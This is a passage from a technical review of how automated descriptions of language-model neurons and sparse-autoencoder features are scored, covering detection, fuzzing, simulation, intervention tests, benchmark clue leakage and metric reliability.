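In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, at least one of the agent's refined descriptions ranked above a single-pass description by the same model for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the benefit of refinement, because up to four refined descriptions competed against one original. If all five were equally good, a refined one would come first 80% of the time. The agent also guides its revisions with the same measures used for the ranking.

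Individual cases are more persuasive. For one feature, the single-pass description was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology, but the agent found that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

The fairest comparison uses texts that neither explainer helped write or choose. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), in which agents search for features that match a given concept, reports that features that looked promising on an agent's own test texts often did poorly on a shared set. One agent chose a feature for Portuguese that activated at 5.56 on a single Portuguese loanword in a control text, but at only 2.96 per token in a Portuguese sentence. Scoring each text by its highest activation would rank the control text above the Portuguese sentence. Averaging the three highest token activations in each text reduced the effect of such isolated spikes.

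### How the passages favour broad or narrow descriptions

A description can be too broad or too narrow, and the choice of test passages largely determines which error lowers the score more. EleutherAI illustrates the two errors with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

Suppose this feature fires strongly after "don't" and weakly after "won't", with each accounting for half of the active passages. The table shows the balanced accuracy each description would get on detection if the scorer applied it without error, assuming that random silent passages don't contain "stop".

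| Active passages | Silent passages | Too narrow: "'stop' after 'don't'" | Too broad: "the word 'stop'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole range | Random | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Strongest only | All contain "stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Whole range | All contain "stop" | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The correct description would score 1 in every row. With the strongest passages and random negatives, the test can't distinguish it from either of the wrong ones. Adding weak responses makes the broad description score higher than the narrow one, and adding near misses does the reverse.

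The passages shown to the explainer have a similar effect. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the passages that activated a unit most strongly led to concise, specific descriptions. These were better at ruling out passages where the unit didn't fire, but missed many where it fired more weakly. Passages from the whole activation range led to broader descriptions, which were sometimes too vague to be useful. The broader descriptions scored higher on average, but the test passages also came from the whole range. A test that used only the strongest passages, as many earlier evaluations did, would not have shown that the specific descriptions missed weaker responses.

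Simulation has the same difficulty with negatives. Choi and colleagues include random passages to penalise broad descriptions. This works for very vague ones, such as "technical terms", but does little to penalise "the word 'stop'", because few random passages contain a "stop" on which the unit does not fire. EleutherAI notes that a simulator could mark the word wherever it appears and still achieve a high correlation.

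Scoring a description on sentences that a model writes from it favours overly narrow descriptions, as CoSy's generated images do, because none of the sentences would test "won't stop". Liu and colleagues' near misses can expose this error, but only if the model that writes them uses "won't" in one.

EleutherAI also tried drawing harder negatives from passages that activate similar features. This should help, but two similar features can fire on the same passage, and the early version did not fully account for that. The 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* likewise treats a description as a hypothesis to test on new positives and hard negatives, and it emphasizes whether the description separates the intended property from the alternatives.

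Some features rarely or never fire in the available text. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and found that, in an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% never activated. Another 15% activated no more than 200 times. On text closer to what the SAE was trained on, only 1% never activated.

Liu and colleagues insert every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, instead of searching existing text. For a single feature, this and the follow-up tests required about an eighth as much text as searching a large collection. The first descriptions scored 72.7%, compared with 82.1% for those based on Neuronpedia's exemplars. After refinement, the scores were closer, at 88.5% and 91.4%. In some cases the method also found activating tokens missing from the available exemplars.

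## Testing descriptions against a unit's effect on the output

OpenAI pointed out that a neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or helping the model count sentences. Detection, fuzzing and simulation can't distinguish these explanations because both predict the same activations, but intervening on the neuron can. Suppressing it should make capitalised words less likely after a full stop if the first explanation is right, or make the model worse at counting sentences if the second is right.

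The simplest intervention is to set the unit's activation to zero, which shows whether a particular answer depends on the unit. Raising the activation, known as steering, shows what the unit promotes. A tester can also replace the unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. This swap is the most demanding test, because the tester has to use the description to predict a specific new answer.

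All these tests need a prediction about the output, but most descriptions cover only the inputs. Testers usually assume that a unit that fires on road vehicles also carries or promotes the idea of road vehicles. That assumption may be wrong, so a description can fail an intervention test even if it is right about the inputs.

### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2's neurons. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and first checked whether these descriptions matched when the neurons fired.

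For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. Huang and colleagues also searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those strings fitted the description. If $D$ is the set of test strings that fit the description and $A$ is the set that make the neuron fire, the scores are

$$P = \frac{|D \cap A|}{|D|}, \qquad R = \frac{|D \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

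Precision is low if the neuron doesn't fire on things that the description covers, and recall is low if it fires on things that the description leaves out. The averages were 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for $F_1$. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

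The recall figure is somewhat harsh on the descriptions. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had seen only the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, and OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring descriptions covered the top-activating behaviour. But the same threshold makes high precision easier to achieve, so it can't explain why the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the strings that matched their descriptions.

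A calculation by Huang and colleagues shows how such descriptions could have scored so well in simulation. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If a share $q$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the random five does is

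$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q .$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the error has about a 0.5% chance of being tested. The rest of the time, the description could get a perfect simulation score even though its precision is only 0.5.

The second part of the audit tested descriptions by swapping a neuron's activations between inputs. For example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The score is the share of input pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer. Huang and colleagues built tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, to test concepts related to numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. About 80,000 of GPT-4's descriptions involved these concepts.

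They also swapped groups of neurons. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to it, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping neurons chosen at random. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept on the test inputs.

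The third group had an advantage because Huang and colleagues chose it using the test inputs. Even so, its success shows that the tasks could detect neurons that mattered and that GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to finding them. The audit is less informative about any one description, because a correctly described neuron that made a small contribution would have failed on its own. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected. In the first layer, they needed the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept, or about 1,280 neurons, to get 80% of the effect.

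Vague wording also made some descriptions hard to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. A tester has to choose an interpretation, and that choice affects the score. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

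### Descriptions based on output words

One reply to the audit is to give the explainer evidence about the unit's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f).$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix. GPT-4o mini receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description.

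The second method, TokenChange, measures a feature's effect by intervening on it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 32 short random prompts through the model, then raised the feature to a fixed high level and ran them again. GPT-4o mini then described the feature from the tokens whose scores had changed the most.

They compared these descriptions with ones based on the inputs that activated the feature most. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is lenient, because one strongly activating sentence could raise the average enough for the description to pass.

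Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test resembles FIND's matching test. They had the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature amplified to four different levels, which produced 12 short texts. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then read the description and picked the set of texts it fitted, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers set the amplification by how much it changed the model's next-token probabilities, because a fixed level might have no effect on the text for one feature and turn the text for another into nonsense.

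Input-based descriptions usually did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. TokenChange had an advantage on the output test because its descriptions came from the same kind of amplification that the test uses. VocabProj never runs the model with the feature amplified, so it had no such advantage, but it still did better than the input-based descriptions.

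Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best overall. On Gemma 2 features, the combined methods beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. The main exception was Transluce's method for Llama neurons, which did best on the input test. It selects descriptions by simulation score, which should help most on that test.

The form of the combination also mattered. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence produced better scores on the input test, while joining the separate descriptions end to end worked best on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a long, detailed description is more likely to lead to at least one activating sentence, and that a short one is easier to match to a set of texts. Some of the difference between methods may therefore come from description length.

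The output scores remained modest, reaching about 66% for features in the residual stream (the running list of numbers each token carries through the layers) and between 45% and 50% for features in the MLP layers. If each description were either fully correct or useless, 66% would mean about half were correct, and 45% to 50% would mean 18% to 25% were. Some good descriptions probably failed because the test is noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest that MLP features may be harder to steer because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually.

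An imprecise description can still pass this test because the other amplified features are random, like FIND's distractors. Amplifying closely related features instead would make the test harder.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features where both had passed the tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection.

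Output evidence can also help find inputs that activate "dead" features, which never fire on the available text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output words to generate prompts that activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that opens a text, so they don't show that the features would fire in ordinary writing.

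### Four ways for a description to fail

A single score can hide why a description matches a unit poorly. Puri and colleagues' *FADE* framework (2025) gives each description four separate scores. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Measure | What it tests | A description that would score poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether new texts written from the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does | "Technical terms", for a feature that responds only to reinforcement learning |
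| Responsiveness | Whether existing passages that contain the concept activate the feature more than passages without it | "Negative contractions", for a feature that fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't" |
| Purity | Whether the passages that activate the feature strongly are limited to the concept | "Road vehicles", for a feature that also fires on winter sports |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activation makes the concept more common in the model's output | "The word 'progress'", for a feature that promotes "whilst" |

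The combination of scores can suggest what to fix. If responsiveness is high but purity is low, the feature may also respond to something the description omits, and the description would need to include it. If only faithfulness is low, the description may be accurate about the inputs, and the explainer needs evidence about the outputs.

In *FADE*, Puri and colleagues found that larger explainers and more examples in the prompt led to better descriptions. They conclude that methods relying on one measure, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results also favour separate scores, since the best method on one of their tests was often not the best on the other. They cite a stronger result by Paulo and colleagues, who found that several scores based on inputs were negatively correlated with a score based on intervention.

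### The neuron that adds "John"

A unit that responds to unrelated inputs can still have a simple effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe neurons both by what makes them fire and by what they contribute to the output.

This is possible because an MLP neuron always writes along the same line. If $x$ is the residual stream at some token, $a$ is the neuron's activation and $w$ is its output vector, the neuron's contribution is

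$$x \leftarrow x + a\,w .$$

The activation changes with the input, but the vector $w$ stays fixed after training, so the neuron can add more or less of $w$, or subtract it, but can't add a different vector. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret these vectors as words and concepts. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

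One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model's output toward "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs might call this neuron polysemantic, because the prompts have little in common apart from their answers. The automated description from Transluce's project covers what activates the neuron and does not mention John.

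The sign of the activation matters too. Neurons in this model multiply two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that can shut off the other. In the "John" neuron, the gate opens only when the activation is negative, so the neuron effectively adds $-w$. A tester who looked only at large positive activations would miss this effect.

Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The estimate concerns what a neuron adds, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs. It depends on what counts as unrelated and on how well the J-lens puts a vector into words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that their vocabulary-based methods may work poorly on features that have no natural name, such as those that track a token's position. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also use the vectors for steering in *Returning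 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

A description that predicts a unit's activations well can also be useful without mentioning the unit's effect on the output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off a neuron in a Qwen model and measured the damage to the model's predictions. They then replaced the missing activations with ones simulated from a description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% as much of the damage as their best possible restoration could. The result comes from researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

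Compared with a correlation, this test gives more weight to the activations that most affect the model's output. But the simulated activations still pass through the neuron's real output vector, so a description that predicted exactly when the "John" neuron was active would restore "John" to the output even if the description never mentioned "John".

### What interventions cannot settle

Suppose either of two neurons can supply the name "John". Switching off one alone doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies the name. A tester who tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Switching off both would reveal their effect, but Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so checking every pair would mean testing about 105 billion of them.

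Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Some of them may be backups that matter only when others fail, or they may all contribute from the start. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons together were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. That is a small number for a whole network, but testing only one neuron could still miss most of the effect.

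Amplification can make a weak effect visible, but it may push the model into a state it never normally enters. In an extreme case, the website *Neuron Persona Library* shows Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" with each neuron pushed in turn. The strongest push was 1.25 times the typical size of the entire residual stream at the neuron's layer. With one neuron pushed up, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus, but that reply is not enough evidence to label the neuron "smallpox".

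Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when only the other prompts in the batch differed. Clear cases were more stable, and 536 of 580 gave the same persona when rerun. But even a stable reply shows only what the neuron can do when pushed that strongly.

Replacing a unit's activation with one from another input keeps the unit within its normal range, but the new activation may still be unnatural alongside the network's other activations, which come from a different text. Setting an activation to zero is similarly unnatural for neurons that are rarely at zero, but not for SAE features, which are inactive most of the time.

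A unit's effect can also depend on which other units are active. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread give an example using the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three features all seem related to blue, judging by the words they promote most, but only one changed the answer when the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number. The researchers collected ten such groups of three to five features. They chose the groups for this property, so the examples don't measure how common it is, but they do show that features with similar descriptions can have different effects on the same prompt.

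Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises the same safety concern in the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A neuron that detects pointed objects might seem harmless, but it could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a representation of socks. A tester who increased the activation of that neuron alone, or used only prompts that didn't involve socks, would have no reason to suspect this.

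## Whether the scores measure the description

Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores depend on the description, but also on how the tester chose, cut and marked the passages, the formula that turns answers into a score, and the network the unit comes from. Several audits have tested how much each of these matters. In some cases, a program could get a high score without using the description.

### How a test item can reveal its answer

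Neuronpedia stores results from many fuzzing tests, in which a scorer judges whether marked tokens fit a description. In an October 2026 preprint, Chen examined 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen SAE features from GPT-2 small and found that simple rules that ignored the descriptions could correctly answer almost all of the items.

A typical run has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't. Neuronpedia cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth, central token in 91.3% of them. The software then marks the strongly active tokens, which nearly always include the central one. Silent passages have no active tokens, so the software marks random positions instead. But it resets its random-number generator to the same seed each time, so it marks the same positions in every silent passage, and these almost never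 include the centre.

Suppose a feature fires on idioms and an active passage contains "over the moon". If the feature fires most strongly on "moon", that word will be marked and in the centre of the passage. A rule that accepts every passage with a marked centre token will get this item right without any information about idioms. Across the 500 features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

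The number of marks also helps distinguish silent passages from active ones. Silent passages averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9, and every silent passage in a run had the same number. A rule that rejected passages with exactly that number scored 0.969.

The centre rule's result is less certain than it looks, because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version and seed Neuronpedia had used. When the marks in silent passages were placed at random instead, the centre rule scored 0.880 and beat the stored scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The counting rule ignores the positions of the marks, so the evidence for it is firmer.

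The audit also doesn't show that the language models used these clues. For the first 50 features, Chen found 16 items per scorer where the centre rule gave the wrong answer. The three scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 active passages whose centre had no mark, and rejected all five silent passages whose centre had one. Sixteen items are too few to rule out some use of the clue. The scorers also did slightly better on features where counting marks worked well, with rank correlations of about 0.3, so they may have used the count to some extent. Still, a score of 0.84 on these items is weak evidence for a description, because a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher.

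The clue takes different forms in other software. Newer Neuronpedia runs for 12 Gemma features use 127-token passages where the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. Counting marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. Delphi, EleutherAI's current scoring software, marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every silent passage but in only 4.3% of active ones. Chen also found that Delphi had already given the explainer 10 of the 50 test passages it selected for each feature. SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, doesn't have this clue because it uses detection and shows the passages without marks.

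### The most that marks can give away

Chen derives an upper limit on the balanced accuracy of any rule that looks only at the marks. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of mark patterns in active passages and $P_-$ the distribution in silent ones. A rule accepts some set $A$ of patterns and rejects the rest. It therefore accepts a share $P_+(A)$ of the active passages and rejects a share $1-P_-(A)$ of the silent ones, so its balanced accuracy is

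$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\big[P_+(A) + 1 - P_-(A)\big] = \tfrac12\big[1 + P_+(A) - P_-(A)\big].$$

The difference $P_+(A)-P_-(A)$ is largest when $A$ contains exactly the patterns that are more common in active passages. This largest difference is called the total variation distance, or TV. Because both distributions add up to 1, it equals half the sum of all the differences between them:

$$\text{TV} = \max_A\big[P_+(A)-P_-(A)\big] = \tfrac12\sum_m \big|P_+(m)-P_-(m)\big|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{BA} \le \frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}.$$

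Here is an invented example in which the only clue is the number of marks.

| Number of marks | Active passages | Silent passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

The total variation distance is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, so no rule based on the count can score above 0.7. A rule that accepts only passages with one mark reaches this limit, because it accepts 50% of the active passages and rejects 90% of the silent ones. For Delphi's 25th token, the distance is 1 − 0.043 = 0.957 and the limit is about 0.978, which is what Chen measured.

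If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of passage, the distance is 0 and any rule that uses only the marks is expected to score 0.5. A tester could match the distributions by giving each silent passage the mark positions of a randomly chosen active one. Chen derived this method but has not built a test with it, so it is unclear how much the language models' scores would change.

### Recognising the passage but not the token

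OpenAI's simulation test calculates one correlation across strongly activating and random passages, so a simulator can score well by predicting which passages are active, even if it can't tell which tokens are responsible.

Chen separates the two abilities. Let $a_{st}$ be the real activation on token $t$ of passage $s$, $\bar a_s$ the passage's average and $\bar a$ the overall average. Then

$$a_{st}-\bar a = (\bar a_s-\bar a) + (a_{st}-\bar a_s).$$

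The first part is the same for every token in a passage, and the second adds up to zero within each passage. The predictions split in the same way. When the two are multiplied and summed to calculate the correlation, the mixed terms cancel, which leaves

$$r = \underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta}_{\text{between passages}} + \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}}_{\text{within passages}} .$$

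Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages (weighted by passage length), and $r_w$ is the correlation between the real and predicted deviations from those averages. The term $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

If a simulator predicts the same value for every token within each passage, $\hat\eta$ is 1 and the second term is zero. Its score is then $r_b\eta$, which can't exceed $\eta$. Predicting each passage's true average gives a score of $\eta$.

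For example, suppose the activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 in one passage and 0, 0, 0, 0 in another. The squared deviations from the overall average add up to 56, of which 8 comes from the difference between the passages, so $\eta=\sqrt{8/56}\approx 0.38$. Predicting 2 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second would score 0.38 without indicating that the third token matters.

On 400 of the GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI described, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160. Knowing only each passage's average activation would therefore have produced a higher average score than GPT-4's token-by-token predictions. No real simulator has the true averages, but OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting 1 for those five and 0 for the others scores 0.227 and beats GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen devised this rule after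 seeing the data, and GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages, so the rule's score is not evidence that GPT-4 used the shortcut.

Telling passages apart is a legitimate use of a description, and detection tests that ability. But a pooled correlation can't show whether a simulator also finds the right tokens. Chen ran the same test with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Jev scored 0.197, which is 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of this lead came from telling passages apart and only 0.010 from finding tokens within them. Jev's score depended on the descriptions, since it fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among the neurons.

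### Testing on natural passages

Cropped passages also make simulation easier, because the peak activation tends to fall at the centre. Predicting 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.732 on Neuronpedia's stored passages. To remove this clue, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the peak fell at a random position. Chen used 49 features, each with about five active passages and five random ones.

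| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, true description | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled description | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, true description | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled description | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen using the real activations | 0.171 |
| True average of each passage | 0.166 |

Jev's result is good evidence that a scorer can use a description to predict activations. Jev beat all the rules, and 0.285 of its 0.331 came from differences within passages. Llama also did much better with the true descriptions, but overall it did no better than choosing the best position for each feature. The test covers only one SAE, and Jev's maker does not disclose how Jev works.

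Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features on the stored passages. Removing the clue may not explain the whole drop to 0.331, because the new passages are also longer and a smaller share of them were chosen because they activate the feature.

In a test specified in advance, Chen found no clear evidence that the clue changes which features score highest. Jev's scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the natural ones and 0.51 with the centre-token rule's scores. In simulated data, however, the test reliably detected reordering only when the cropping had a weight of at least 0.7 in the scores, so it could have missed a smaller effect. These results are a reason to distrust the level of scores on cropped passages, but not yet the rankings based on them.

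### Formulas that miss a wrong description

Even with good passages, a scoring formula can be insensitive to errors in the description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
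| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, the description "animal" gets the same recall as "pet", because recall penalises only omissions. "Dog" gets the same precision as "pet", since precision penalises only excess breadth. Overlap (also called intersection over union) is highest only for the correct description. It is the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do either.

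Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. They started with labels showing which inputs fit a neuron's correct description. In the missing-labels test, they removed about half of these labels at random to simulate a description that was too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added labels to random inputs, roughly doubling the total, to simulate one that was too broad. A formula passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, with both real and idealised neurons.

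The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons.

| Formula | Example of its use | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | People rating the top exemplars | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection and fuzzing | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC, generated against control inputs | CoSy | 52.8% | 100% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | OpenAI's simulation test | 87.8% | 60.3% |
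| Correlation, random inputs only | – | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | Huang and colleagues' audit | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 formulas passed: F1, overlap, correlation on random inputs, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Most of the others failed because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on one passage in 1,000 and its description fits twice as many passages as it should. The extra passages are only about 0.1% of the passages where the unit doesn't fire, so balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995. But F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, because half of the passages that fit the description don't activate the unit.

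The formulas that passed require a lot of scoring when a feature is rare. If a feature fires on one passage in 10,000, a random sample needs about a million passages to include 100 active ones, and a scorer has to read them all. Testers add extra active passages to avoid this.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with known roles to check whether each formula gave correct descriptions higher scores than incorrect ones. Correlation on random inputs did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0. It fell to 0.66 when half of the inputs were the most activating ones.

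A formula can pass both tests and still be unreliable on some sets of passages. Correlation passes both, but the centre-token rule gets a high correlation on Neuronpedia's cropped passages. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

### High scores from random networks

A description can also be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights of a similar magnitude. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE.

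In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

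That control helps explain the result. A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still represents the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find features that fire on particular words. Heap and colleagues' examples include features for "papers", "small" and "tasks". The description "the word 'papers'" could be correct and deserve a high score, but that score would not be evidence that the network had learned something interesting.

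Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $i$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of $\log 8$. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models, as expected if the features become more abstract, but stayed low in the random ones. Heap and colleagues claim that the average score can't show that SAEs find something of value in trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing.

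Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction could turn no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In others, either the directions or the weights that determine when features fire stayed completely random. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The gap is small, but each score comes from a single training run, and even the most restricted version could learn its remaining weights.

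Scores may also partly reflect how recognisable a unit's pattern is. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) removes the description from the test. People or language models see several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and try to pick out the intruder. Human success correlated with both fuzzing scores (0.69) and detection scores (0.50), so a feature with an obvious pattern tends to score well on description tests too. Comparisons between explainers should therefore use the same units, because an explainer tested on easier features would have an unfair advantage.

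### When the settings change the score

A feature's score can change greatly even if the feature stays the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features from two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

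where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in the same feature's score when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that the change makes no difference, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
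|---|---|---|---|
| Which active passages were drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Drawing different passages from the same text changed which features scored highest. For simulation and detection, the top ten features from two draws overlapped about as much as two random selections would. Anyone who chooses a few features to study because they scored highly may therefore get a different set from another draw.

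Averages were steadier, with Pythia's average detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But differences between SAE designs were also small. For Pythia's simulation scores, which passages were drawn accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE design for less than 7%, so in a study with a single draw, noise could easily look like a better design.

The intraclass correlation can be low even when the scores aren't very noisy. If all the features are about equally easy to describe, even small changes in a feature's score will be large compared with the differences between features. The study also used only one scorer and one layer per model.

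Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that no one should rely on fuzzing alone, because rewording a description could greatly change its score. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that fuzzing matched human ratings better than detection did. The two studies used different scoring formulas, which may explain some of the disagreement. A score can also match human ratings on average and still be unreliable for individual features.

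A neuron may need a different description when the text collection changes. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. One neuron's top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels showed characters taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

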